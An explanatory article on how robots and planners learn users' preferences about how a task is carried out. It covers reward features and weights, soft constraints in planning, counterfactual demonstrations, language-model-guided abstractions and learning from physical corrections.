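# Human preferences about how a task is done: how agents learn what individual users want

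## What is a preference about how a task is done?

An *execution preference* is a preference about how an agent carries out a task, among ways that all complete it. For example, two people may both want a robot to hand them a cup, but one wants it quickly and the other wants the arm to move cautiously. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduce the problem with nearly the same example in *Improving through Interaction*, and add that many users lack the expertise to specify formally what they want. Most research on execution preferences is in robotics and machine learning, with an older branch in automated planning. It applies equally to software, such as a program that arranges a trip.

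### Agents, policies and trajectories

An *agent* is any system that repeatedly observes its situation and acts on it. In *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026), the agent is a robot arm. Its situation at a given moment consists of joint angles, camera images and readings from a touch sensor, and an action is a set of speeds for the joints. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at the task.

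A policy covers situations that may never come up, while a trajectory is one particular thing that happened, which a person can watch and dislike. So researchers who want to know what a user likes mostly show that user trajectories. Dennler and colleagues point out that the definition of a trajectory fits sequences of images, sounds or touch sensations as well as movements.

Robledo and colleagues separate the task, which is what the robot should do, from the *style*, which is how it should do it. For example, pushing a door is a task, and pushing it slowly or forcefully is a style. They formalize style as an extra input to the policy, alongside the situation. Without this input, a policy trained on both gentle and forceful pushes has no way to choose between them, because the examples contain different actions for the same arm in front of the same door.

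*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of simulated household tasks for testing whether robots respect personal preferences. Its definition is close to the one used here, in that a preference selects among feasible trajectories that all complete the requested task. The paper sorts preferences into levels by the part of the task they constrain, and illustrates each level with the instruction to put a mug on the table.

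A *motion preference* constrains the path: keep the gripper and the mug away from one area of the table on the way. A *skill preference* changes how the robot performs one step, for instance by turning the mug so that the handle faces outward as it lands. The third level, which they call a *user profile*, bears on the choice of object or place. A user who likes to protect table surfaces gets the mug on a coaster. (Whether a mug on a coaster is "on the table" is a question that will come back.)

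The benchmark contains 37 single preferences: 8 about motion, such as "slow down" or "move higher"; 14 about skill, such as "pick by handle" or "push instead of pick-and-put"; and 15 about objects and places, such as "prefer sour sauces". Fifteen survey participants rated how plausible these would be in a real household, giving them an average of 8.35 out of 10. This is some evidence that the preferences are realistic, though people can find a preference plausible without having it. Li and colleagues deliberately included only preferences that words can express and a program can measure. This excludes many preferences that fit the general definition, such as wanting the robot to move "less creepily".

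### Putting a number on a trajectory

An agent needs a preference in a form it can compute with, usually a *reward function*, which is a rule that scores behaviour and that the agent maximises through training or planning. The user starts with something more like a ranking. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. They consider three forms the task could take: a set of policies that Alice finds acceptable, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. A ranking of trajectories can cover how Bob reaches a goal as well as whether he does, so it is the natural way to express execution preferences. Alice may leave many pairs unranked. On this view, her ranking *is* the task, and the reward function is used to convey it to Bob.

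Abel and colleagues proved that each kind of task includes cases that no reward function can capture if the reward at each step depends only on that step and not on the history. Suppose a robot delivers coffee in two legs and the user wants it to go at the same speed on both, whether fast or slow. If the robot goes fast on the first leg, going fast on the second must earn more reward than going slow. If it goes slow on the first leg, going slow on the second must earn more. No step-by-step reward can meet both requirements unless the description of the situation on the second leg includes the speed on the first.

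The way out is to score the trajectory as a whole, through its *features*. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as speed or distance from a laptop, and "change of pace between the legs" is a perfectly good one. The standard assumption is then that the user's score is a weighted sum:

R(trajectory) = w · φ(trajectory)

Here φ(trajectory) is the list of feature values and w is the list of *feature weights*, numbers that say how much this user cares about each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. A positive weight means the user wants more of the feature, and a negative weight means less. Dennler and colleagues defend this seemingly crude model of what people want on the ground that the features can be as complicated as one likes. That seems right, but it leaves the difficulty to whoever has to supply the features.

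*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a scene in which a simulated arm carries a cup of coffee over a cluttered table. Four features matter to the task: distance from a laptop, height above the table, distance from a person, and how upright the cup stays. The scene also contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, but the simulated user gives them a weight of zero. Closeness to the apple is therefore a *task-irrelevant concept*, a property of the scene that should make no difference to the behaviour this user wants.

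A simplified version with two features, speed and distance from the laptop, shows how people can disagree. A robot can bring the coffee by route A, which is fast but passes close to the laptop, or by route B, which is slow but stays well away from it. Each feature is scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning faster or further away. A user with weights (0.8, 0.2) cares mostly about speed, while a user with weights (0.3, 0.7) cares mostly about distance from the laptop.

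| | Speed | Laptop clearance | Score, weights (0.8, 0.2) | Score, weights (0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Route B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

For the first user, route A scores 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 and route B scores 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. With the second user's weights, route B scores higher. Route A gains 0.6 in speed over route B and loses 0.7 in clearance, so a user prefers A exactly when the weight on speed is more than 7/6 of the weight on clearance. Both routes deliver the coffee, so a measure of *task success*, whether the robot completed the task, gives both routes the maximum score for both users. Distinguishing the routes requires a separate measure of *preference satisfaction*, whether the robot did the task the way the user wanted.

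People do not choose with the consistency of a sum, especially between options that look alike. The usual way to allow for this is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person picks one option over the other:

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as the gap grows. With the scores in the table, the first user picks route A about 58% of the time and the second picks route B about 58% of the time. These preferences are surprisingly weak for two people with such different priorities because of the scale of the scores. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) includes a "rationality" factor, β, that multiplies every score before the exponential. At β = 10, the same two users pick their favourite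 route 97% and 96% of the time. At β = 0, they pick either route with equal probability, and as β grows without limit, the probability that they pick the higher-scoring route approaches 1.

Multiplying all the weights by ten has the same effect as setting β to 10, so choices alone cannot distinguish a user who cares a lot from a user who answers carefully. Merker and colleagues cap the overall size of the weights, which at least keeps the scale within bounds. The formula also uses only differences between scores, so the first user's 0.84 for route A and the second user's 0.75 for route B are not evidence that the first user is happier.

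The formula also works with scores that are not weighted sums. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) credits it to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry and applies it to scores from a learned reward model. Each trajectory's score is the sum of the model's outputs over all its steps. Dennler and colleagues use a version for more than two options, in which the probability of choosing an option is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options.

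### Wishes as soft constraints

Planning researchers had met the same problem earlier, in work that involved no learning. Classical planning is the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and many domains have too many such sequences. Son and Pontelli's mid-2000s paper *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* describes a three-leg trip with ten ways to travel each leg, which gives a thousand plans. Most travellers would reject the plan of walking the whole way, but someone who wants to visit the neighbours might accept no other. A car-sick traveller would rather walk than drive, and a poor student would rather cycle than pay for a taxi.

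Son and Pontelli distinguished such wishes from goals, since a plan must satisfy the goal but need not satisfy the preferences. They compared this to the distinction between hard constraints, which every solution must meet, and soft ones. Their language let users state preferences about situations, actions and whole trajectories, and rank those preferences.

At about the same time, Gerevini and Long (2006) added soft constraints to the standard language of the international planning competitions in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*. They defined a soft constraint as a condition on the trajectory that the user would like met but will give up if meeting it takes too many resources or conflicts with something else. Violating a constraint adds a penalty, and the best plan has the lowest total. In one of their examples, three preferences have penalties of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates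 the second and third scores 6, so it is better than a plan that violates the first and third, which scores 11.

This is effectively a weighted sum of features, except that the features count violations and the user writes the penalties by hand. Because violations are only counted, a near miss is penalized as much as a collision. Writing the penalties also takes more care than it might seem. Gerevini and Long show two ways of writing the wish that all tourists visit Paris, which differ only in the order of the phrases. If a plan leaves out ten tourists, the first version counts one violation and the second counts ten. By 2008 there were enough languages for expressing preferences over plans that Baier and McIlraith (2008) could review the field in *Planning with Preferences*, but these languages are useful only to people who already know which preferences to write down.

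### Where the task stops and the manner begins

Whether part of a trajectory counts as task or manner depends on what the instruction includes, not on the trajectory itself. Route A completes the task "bring me coffee" in an unwelcome way, but it fails if the instruction is "bring me coffee and keep it well away from the laptop". A user can make any execution preference part of the task this way, as long as they can put it into words.

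Li and colleagues recognize this problem and argue that a preference is a variable independent of the goal. It constrains how the robot achieves the goal without replacing it, so they consider their setting different from simply redefining the task. The argument is convincing for preferences about motion and skill, which change neither the scene nor the wording of the task. It is less convincing for choices of object and place, because the researchers sometimes have to add an object, such as a red one for a user who prefers red, and make the task's wording abstract enough to cover both the ordinary behaviour and the preferred one. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it makes what counts as a preference depend on how the task is worded.

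One of the fifteen profile preferences in Li and colleagues' benchmark is "serve double portion", which arguably changes what service a person receives rather than how it is done. The benchmark also seems to treat the profile preferences as part of the task itself. When Li and colleagues tested six *vision-language-action models* (robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements) on these preferences without extra training, each model's success rate was identical to its satisfaction score, which suggests that the check for success already included the preference.

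The distinction between a task and how it is done is also unclear when an instruction doesn't fully specify the task. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) deals with requests like "assist the student", addressed to a robot at a university reception desk. The right response might be to walk the student to the washroom or to do something else. The robot has to infer the task itself from what this receptionist tends to ask for before a preference about how to do it can apply.

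Planning has a formal version of the objection. In *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, Keyder and Geffner (2014) proved that any planning problem with soft goals can be converted into one with only hard goals and action costs. For each soft goal, they add a dummy hard goal that the planner can reach at zero cost if the plan achieved the soft goal, or at a cost equal to the soft goal's value if it did not.

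In the coffee example, suppose route A takes 2 units of effort, route B takes 4, and the user values "the cup stayed clear of the laptop" at 5. In the original problem, route A is worth 0 − 2 = −2 and route B is worth 5 − 4 = 1. In the rewritten problem, the missed wish adds 5 to route A's total, making it 2 + 5 = 7, while route B's total is 4. Route B wins both times, and the proof shows that rewriting never changes the order of the plans. On 110 test problems, an ordinary cost-minimising planner working on the rewritten versions found the best plan, or tied for it, in almost nine cases out of ten, far ahead of planners built specially for soft goals. Keyder and Geffner's soft goals concern the state in which a plan ends. *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) extended the approach to wishes about the whole trajectory.

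So the formal boundary can move, but the rewriting keeps the value of 5 that the user puts on clearance. If the user valued clearance at only 1, the rewritten costs would be 3 for route A and 4 for route B, and the robot would go past the laptop. Writing the wish into the goal as a flat requirement loses this information. In Son and Pontelli's example, a traveller has to get to the airport and prefers a taxi to driving. If the preference is a soft constraint, the traveller drives when there is no taxi, whereas a hard constraint would leave no plan at all. It is therefore useful to distinguish what an outcome must have from what the user would give something up to get, and most wishes about how a task is done are of the second kind.

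Longer instructions often don't fully convey such preferences either, because people rarely specify how much of something they want. Both coffee drinkers could truthfully tell the robot to be quick and mind the laptop, yet they want different routes. Robledo and colleagues found a similar problem with pressure. Their simulated robot wipes a table at one of five heights, with lower heights pressing harder, and a language model, standing in for a human annotator, describes each wipe. It used the phrase "moderate contact" for two different heights. A request for "a bit more pressure than before" is even harder to convert into an exact force. This is partly why they had a language model choose a point on a learned scale of styles instead of giving the words directly to the policy.

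A preference can outlast a single task. Someone who dislikes cups near laptops will probably still dislike them there tomorrow, when the instruction is about tea. Li and colleagues include a preference in their benchmark only if it can be reused across several tasks or layouts, which is a reasonable test of whether it belongs to the person rather than the task. Some of their prompts imply the preference instead of stating it. "Speed up" becomes a remark that guests will use the items immediately, and "pick the mug by its handle" becomes a remark that the mug has just come out of the microwave. The remark is part of the request, but the task goal and the check on the preference don't change.

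The distinction between completing a task and satisfying a preference about how it is done matters most for measurement. Li and colleagues report the share of attempts in which the robot completed the task and, separately, an average satisfaction score in which each attempt scores 0, ¼, ¾ or 1. A failed attempt scores 0 for satisfaction no matter how the robot moved, and the task takes priority when it conflicts with a preference. These are conventions, and someone who would rather go without coffee than risk the laptop might object to them. A robot that always takes route A would score 100% for success with both coffee drinkers, and only the satisfaction score would show that one of them wanted route B.

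## Why do designers not know which details matter to a user, and how can the user show them?

The company that builds a coffee robot never meets the people who will drink the coffee, and it has to train the robot before any of them has complained about a laptop. There are three ways it can fail to know what its customers want.

Designers may not know a user's *feature weights*, or how much each feature matters to that user. For example, they may have thought of speed and laptop clearance but can't tell which matters more to a given customer. Customers can show this, at least roughly, by choosing between behaviours.

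A robot may lack a feature for something the user cares about. If the user cares about noise and the robot has no way to measure it, no choice of weights on its existing features will make the robot quieter until someone teaches it the noise feature.

It also may not know which *differences between scenes* the robot should ignore. The cup may be red or blue, and there may or may not be an apple on the table. These differences change the camera image, so they may change how the robot moves, and it depends on the customer whether they should.

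An agent that adds up a list of features can ignore a difference by giving that feature a weight of zero, as Merker and colleagues' simulated user did with the apple. But many robot policies are neural networks that turn camera images directly into movements, with no list of features to weight. Such a policy can react to anything in the picture, including things that never varied during training. Someone has to train it to ignore the apple, and that person has to know that this user wants the apple ignored.

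A user's demonstration shows what to do, but not which details the behaviour depended on. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a robot arm carries a mug past a person and a laptop. The user might want the mug near the person, or away from the laptop, or both, or might just like curved paths. Picking the better of two trajectories is less work for the user, but each answer gives at most one bit of information, and Hwang and colleagues note that learning a single reward function this way often takes thousands of answers.

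### The glass mug

In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) studied differences that a robot should ignore. In their example, a user buys a factory-trained robot and tells it "get my mug", and the robot crashes. The user's mug is glass, and the robot saw only ceramic and metal mugs in the factory.

The usual fix is *data augmentation*, which means copying training examples, changing something in the copies that should not matter, and keeping the actions the same. If a glass mug has about the same size and shape as a ceramic one, the movements for the ceramic mug will also work for the glass one. But this user may think of the glass object as a cup and mean only a ceramic one by "my mug". Then the material matters, and augmentation would teach the robot to fetch the wrong thing. More factory data would not help, because two customers with the same robot and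 the same glass object could mean different things by "my mug" and need opposite training.

Peng and colleagues distinguish two changes between the factory and the home. Suppose a policy learns in one set of scenes with a reward function R, then works in new scenes for a user whose reward function is R′. A *state shift* is a change in the scenes. A familiar object may have a new property, as when the mug is glass, or a new object may appear, such as a cat. A *reward shift* is a difference between R and R′. For example, a robot trained to "get the fruit" may have learned only from apples, while the user would be happy with any fruit.

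Anyone who can compare the new scene with the training data could, in principle, spot a state shift, but only the user can reveal a reward shift. A concept is task-irrelevant if it makes no difference under R′, so nobody can tell which concepts are irrelevant without knowing something about R′.

(The mug example is about which object the user means, so it is closer to the task than to the manner of doing it. The same reasoning applies to a user who wants glass carried more slowly than ceramic.)

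### From a failed attempt to a retrained policy

In their method, called DFA after the three words of the title, the robot attempts the task in the user's scene, and the user says whether the attempt was acceptable. If it wasn't, the user demonstrates the task once in the same scene.

A program then looks for a change to the scene that would have made the old policy act as the user did. It represents the scene as a list of objects and their concepts, such as colour, shape and material. It edits the list, generates an image of the edited scene and runs the policy there. Of all the edits that work, it keeps the smallest:

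minimise: the number of concepts that differ between the real scene and the edited one

subject to: |aₜ(edited) − aₜ(user)| < ε at every step t

Here aₜ(edited) is the policy's action at step t in the edited scene, aₜ(user) is the action the user demonstrated at that step, and ε is a small tolerance. Suppose the policy still crashes when only the coffee table's colour is changed, but fetches the mug properly when the mug is ceramic, whether or not the table's colour is changed too. The search returns the ceramic mug alone, because that edit changes one concept rather than two.

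The policy's run in the edited scene is a *counterfactual demonstration*, and the user watches it alongside the failure. At this point the procedure has established that the policy depends on the mug's material, but not whether the user wants it to. The user is then asked whether the material should matter for what they want.

If the user says the material shouldn't matter, the program copies the user's demonstration for every material on its list, changing the images but not the actions. If the user says it should, the program keeps only the original demonstration. In both cases, the policy is then *fine-tuned*, or trained further, to imitate the collected examples. The cycle repeats until the user stops reporting failures.

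In the most complex test setting, an object could have any of 81 colours, so one demonstration and the user's answer that colour doesn't matter yield 81 training examples. Without that answer, a designer could vary everything, but 29 shapes and 81 colours make 2,349 combinations for a single object, and some of these altered copies of the demonstration would teach the robot to disregard things the user cares about.

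The program searches by brute force, trying every value of every concept. As a shortcut, it first checks whether an object's presence affects the policy at all. Peng and colleagues concede that this search may be impractical outside a simulator.

### Can people see what went wrong?

One alternative to the search is to ask the user which concepts matter. Peng and colleagues tried this in a pilot with five people and a simulated robot arm that moves objects around a table. Each person saw five tasks, and no one picked out the relevant concepts better than chance.

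Two of the five participants listed too much. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", only the two shapes mattered, but they added the colours because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three listed too little. For "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they chose the goal's colour but left out its shape. It didn't occur to them that the robot might one day face a blue goal that wasn't a pan. Five people is a tiny sample, but the mistakes are believable because it is hard to list the ways a scene could have been different.

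The main study had 20 participants, who gave 240 responses on 12 tasks each. The tasks came from three simulated settings:

- a dot that moves to a coloured goal, with four possible colours
- a small maze in which the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal
- the robot arm from the pilot, with its much longer lists of shapes and colours

Each task had changed since training. The change was a new object colour or shape, a distracting object, or something outside the concept list, such as the goal's location. Participants watched the agent fail, named the concept they thought was responsible, and said whether it should matter. They named the right concept significantly more often in all three settings when they saw a counterfactual demonstration (p < 0.001), and the improvement was largest with the robot arm.

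Peng and colleagues call their study a between-subjects comparison, but they also say that the counterfactual came after the first answer on each task, and that the same questions were then asked again. If each person answered twice, part of the gain could come from having a second look.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) provide cleaner evidence on this point in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. They randomly divided 70 people into two groups. Everyone watched a simulated agent fail to make coffee from strange recipes after the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. One group also saw generated images of how the scene would have needed to look for the agent to act correctly. That group identified the cause of the failure 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the other group and about 6% for random guessing, and took no longer to do so.

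When Singh and colleagues removed an object that the recipe didn't need, 27% of people found the cause with the images and only 3% without. DFA is meant to repair agents that depend on something irrelevant, and people seem to find this problem the hardest to diagnose. They deliberately trained their agents to be brittle and did not retrain them afterwards, so the study supports the diagnosis step but doesn't test the rest of DFA.

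### Does the feedback improve the policy?

Peng and colleagues took the cases in which the changed concept was irrelevant and fine-tuned policies under four conditions. The first used no human feedback and augmented concepts at random. The second and third matched the accuracy of people who had seen only the failure and of people who had also seen a counterfactual, respectively. The fourth always augmented the correct concept. They tested each policy on ten new tasks that fitted the user's reward. More accurate feedback produced better policies from the same demonstrations.

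In the human conditions, the researchers augmented the correct concept at the rate participants had named it and a random concept otherwise, so this ordering is unsurprising. The experiment therefore measures how much an accurate diagnosis helps the policy, but it doesn't follow any one person from complaint to repaired robot.

The result most relevant to preferences is that participants judged each concept against the goal they were given, rather than applying one general view about colour. In the tests of reward shifts, each participant received a reward along with the task, and the same change of scene could be irrelevant under one reward ("go to any goal") but relevant under another ("go to the yellow goal"). For example, if the task is to reach the blue object and the counterfactual shows that the robot would have behaved as demonstrated had the object been red, the participant should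 answer that colour can't be ignored. Participants rejected counterfactuals that did not fit their reward 79% of the time, and their answers differed significantly between the two kinds of reward.

In the other 21% of cases, a participant would have told the robot to ignore something the task depended on. A wrong answer like this does more damage than a missing one, because augmentation spreads the mistake across every value on the list.

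### Whose preference was it?

The participants' preferences came from rewards that the researchers assigned, and the demonstrations came from an *oracle*, a program that already knows the right behaviour. The study shows that people who have been told what to want can recognise when a counterfactual conflicts with it, which the method requires. It does not show whether DFA can recover a preference that the user already had, and a user who has never thought about mug materials may not have a preference about them until the robot asks.

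The search could also fail on human demonstrations. The policy's actions must stay within ε of the user's at every step, so if the user hesitates or takes a slightly different path, there may be no edit that qualifies. The same would happen if the user objected to how the robot moves. Someone who wants the arm to move half as fast will demonstrate slow movements, and if the policy never moves slowly, no change to the colour of the mug will produce them. DFA can identify which differences a robot should ignore when the robot can already make the right movements.

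Peng and colleagues acknowledged two further assumptions, that somebody supplies the list of concepts and that an image editor can change one concept at a time. The second assumption looks much easier to meet now. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), a method for finding the conditions under which a robot policy fails, uses off-the-shelf tools to edit real images from a robot's overhead and wrist cameras according to written instructions, with plausible lighting and shadows. However, the people testing the robot still choose which factors to vary, so somebody still has to supply the list. DFA also treats a concept as irrelevant either for one value or for all of them, while a user might accept blue and green but not red.

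### Letting a language model propose the preference

Language models learn a lot from ordinary text about what people tend to care about in a kitchen, so they are an obvious source of candidate concepts. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, used one to simplify scenes. In their method, LGA, they give the model an instruction and a description of the scene and ask which features matter. The policy then learns from a *state abstraction*, a version of the scene that contains only those features.

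LGA works as long as the instruction mentions everything important. Suppose a user tells a robot to throw away a can, and demonstrates by steering it around a drill on the floor in one scene and straight across a shirt in another. The instruction mentions neither object, so LGA removes both. The policy then receives two scenes that look the same but have different paths, and it cannot learn when to take which.

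In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) use this clash to infer what matters to the user. If the user behaved differently in two scenes that look identical after simplification, the simplification must have removed something that matters to them. Their method, PLGA, searches the demonstrations for such pairs. For each pair, it tells the language model GPT-4 what the scenes have in common, how they differ, and that the user took different trajectories. GPT-4 returns a list of possible preferences, such as "avoid electronics", with confidence scores that add up to 1.

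In the passive version, PLGA uses the preference with the highest score. It then prompts GPT-4 to judge whether each possible object type and colour is relevant given that preference. The method's main attraction is that GPT-4 would judge a laptop relevant even if no demonstration had contained one.

The active version of PLGA first checks how spread out the scores are, using *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty. Two candidates with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 0.3, and four candidates with scores of 0.25 each have an entropy of about 1.4 (using natural logarithms). If the entropy is above a threshold of 1, PLGA stops guessing and asks the user to describe the preference in words.

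#### Simulations and a user study

The first experiments covered nine preferences in a simulated table-top setting, three each for picking things up, putting them down and sweeping. Most people would share these preferences, such as wanting a ripe tomato or keeping food away from a hot stove while sweeping. A program gave 20 demonstrations for each, half with the critical feature present and half without, and the tests included cases left out of training. Policies trained with PLGA tended to succeed more often than those trained with LGA or directly on images, but the difference was statistically significant for only four of the nine preferences.

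A language model trained on ordinary text should know the preferences that most people share, but personal ones are harder to learn. To study these, Peng and colleagues gave 12 people short background stories, such as one in which guests were coming to dinner. The participants then described in their own words the food or dish they had in mind, or the object they wanted to avoid. In another condition, they corrected a list of relevant features that the language model had drafted. They found describing the preference less effortful and much less frustrating than editing the list, and there was no significant difference in how well they rated their own performance.

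The policies that used people's own descriptions also did better than the passive methods. The strongest passive method was LGA, which ignores preferences. So when the preference was personal, having the model guess it was no better than leaving it out, and the improvement came from asking people.

This is closer to recovering a real preference than anything in the DFA study, because the participants filled in the details themselves. However, Peng and colleagues scored the results by treating the participants' hand-edited lists as the correct answers. They cited the DFA paper among the evidence that people can select features this way, but in the DFA pilot, which used the same simulator, none of five people did so better than chance. Correcting a draft may be easier than starting from nothing, but nobody checked these lists against anything else.

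The researchers also tried passive PLGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. The demonstrations showed Spot walking across a shirt and going around a drill. In new scenes, it went around a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers. Most of the failures came from the image-captioning software, which sometimes detected an object without describing it properly. The researchers chose the preference for avoiding electronics themselves, so the trial shows that an inferred preference can carry over to new objects on a physical robot, but it didn't test whether that preference matched a particular user's.

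### Using how the behaviour differed

PLGA gives the language model evidence that the user's path changed, but not how it changed. Someone who goes out of their way to pass close to the drill gives the model the same evidence as someone who avoids the drill, so the model has to rely on what people usually want.

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, supplies the missing information. It gives the language model two complete trajectories: the user's demonstration and the best path the robot can find under its current reward function. The model names one feature that would explain the difference and writes code to measure it. Standard methods then fit a weight for the new feature, and the process repeats until the robot's path matches the demonstration.

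This method mainly finds missing features, but it also helps keep out irrelevant ones. When a language model proposed all the features at once from a description of the task, it included many that didn't matter, such as the robot's position relative to every object in the room. Adding one feature at a time, and only when the demonstration shows it is needed, avoids many of these. In tests with new goals, rated from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best, the method scored 0.90 when the hidden preference was to keep coffee away from a laptop, against 0.63 for a model that proposed both features and weights. When the preference was to keep away from a person, the method scored 0.66 and the comparison model 0.67. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when the assumptions built into the language model match what the user wants, which seriously limits it for anyone with unusual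 tastes.

### Training a reward function to ignore things

Hwang and colleagues deal with irrelevant details most directly. In their experiments, a robot arm delivers a mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. A language model reads an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" and produces a *mask*, which marks each number as relevant or irrelevant.

The simplest use of a mask would be to delete everything marked irrelevant, but then a single wrong mark hides something the user cares about. So they put a penalty into the training of the reward function r instead:

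penalty = sum over irrelevant numbers j of |r(scene with j altered at random) − r(scene)|

The penalty rises if moving the person changes the score when the person is supposed to be irrelevant. Training balances this penalty against fitting the demonstrations, so strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh a bad mask. DFA does something similar with data: it changes what the user has called irrelevant and requires the actions to stay the same.

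The simulated users could want more of, want less of, or not care about each of five features. Leaving out the user who cares about none of them gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences. The penalty reached similar accuracy to a method that used the instruction only as an extra input, with up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. Deleting the marked numbers worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks produced by the language model.

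The quality of the masks depended heavily on the instruction. People often say only "stay away" or "table". To clarify such commands, the language model compares the user's demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and infers what the user was avoiding or approaching. It got this right 76% of the time.

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were really relevant | Share of relevant numbers that the model marked |
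|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 71% | 88% |

The errors mostly come from keeping too many details. Clarifying an instruction removed many false marks but also a few correct ones. On a physical arm, the gap between the method's chosen trajectories and the best available ones was 45% smaller than the comparison method's, or 59% smaller with perfect masks. Two experts gave all 1,200 demonstrations on the arm, each time acting out one of 50 preferences. Two years after DFA, this line of work still mostly used assigned preferences.

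### Who decides what is irrelevant?

Several newer systems decide which details matter without asking the user. In *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) found that distracting objects and backgrounds could cut a robot's success rate by up to 40%. Their program finds parts of the camera image that affect the policy but are irrelevant to the task, and edits them before the policy receives the image. *StageCraft* (2026) uses a model that handles both images and text to identify the objects that make a policy fail, and proposes the smallest rearrangement of the physical scene that would help. *DIVA* (2026) weakens the parts of the policy's internal representation that have little to do with the instruction.

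This is a sensible approach for a robot that drops cups whenever there is a new tablecloth, and it requires no input from the user. But it determines which details are relevant from the task or the instruction. The drill in the PLGA example is unrelated to throwing away a can, so such a system could well filter it out. The robot would then reliably walk over the drill, and a benchmark that measured only task success would show an improvement.

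Other work keeps the user involved and relaxes some of DFA's assumptions. *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024) bases preferences on general concepts, such as how fragile an object is, and lets users add new concepts in their own words, so the list no longer has to be complete in advance. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a language model interprets what a user says while correcting the robot and marks the features that the remark is about. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a model searches a user's unlabelled past behaviour for the preference that applies to the current task.

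*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) suggests that people don't mention a step if they think every route to the goal includes it. Someone who believes that the only way to the kitchen is through the hall won't tell a robot to check the hall on its way, even if they want it checked. If the robot knows another route, the step may never happen. The paper proposes that the robot ask about any such step that it can't carry out, on the assumption that people can recognise what they want when they see it described. DFA's participants did roughly that with counterfactuals, after the pilot group had failed to produce the same information unprompted. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) extends the idea to features that a robot has learned badly. The robot names the feature before it requests another demonstration.

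## What if the agent lacks the feature a user cares about, or was taught it badly?

A robot arm carries a cup past someone who finds it too close and pushes it away. The robot has features for its height above the table and for the tilt of the cup, but none for its distance from people. The push moves the arm sideways and, by accident, slightly down. From then on the robot carries the cup lower, and it has learned nothing about keeping its distance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, start from this failure, which follows directly from the usual way of learning from a push:

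new w = old w + α × (φ(pushed path) − φ(planned path))

Here w is the list of feature weights, φ adds up each feature over a path, and α is a small step size. If the push lowers the total for height from 5.0 to 4.6 and α is 0.5, the weight on height falls by 0.2, and the next path will be lower. The distance from the person changed much more than the height did, but φ has no entry for it. Tracking uncertainty about the weights doesn't help, because no candidate set of weights includes one for that distance.

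### Learning less from a push the robot can't explain

The remedy that Bobu and colleagues propose relies on effort. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it down. Someone who pushes hard sideways and gets a small drop was probably after something else. So the robot works out the weakest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

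β̂ = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The number k is 7 for an arm with seven joints, and ‖u‖² is the squared strength of the push. β̂ is an estimate of the choice model's rationality factor β, which researchers usually fix in advance. Suppose the actual push has a squared strength of 10, and a straight downward push of squared strength 1 would have lowered the arm just as much. Then β̂ is 7/18, or about 0.4. If the actual push had a squared strength of 1.2 instead, β̂ would be 17.5, and the robot could fairly assume that the person cared about height.

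To find out what values of β̂ to expect, the researchers asked 12 people to push a robot arm as it carried a cup. Each push was meant to correct one feature: the distance from the table, the distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The researchers then computed β̂ as if the robot had known only some of these features. It was significantly higher when the known features included the one the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when they did not. Pushes about an unknown feature still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learns from every push would learn many wrong lessons.

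These data give a probability that a new push is about a known feature, and the robot scales its update accordingly, from no change in the weights when the push certainly isn't about one to the full update when it certainly is.

Another 12 people then corrected a robot that learned as they pushed it. It had the relevant feature in two tasks and lacked it in two others. Without the feature, the cautious robot stayed closer to the ideal path than one that learned fully from every push (p = 0.001). With the feature, there was no significant difference (p = 0.9991), so the caution did little harm. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes from the cautious robot (p = 0.0046), but did not rate it significantly higher for doing the task the way they wanted. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a push about personal space still comes too close.

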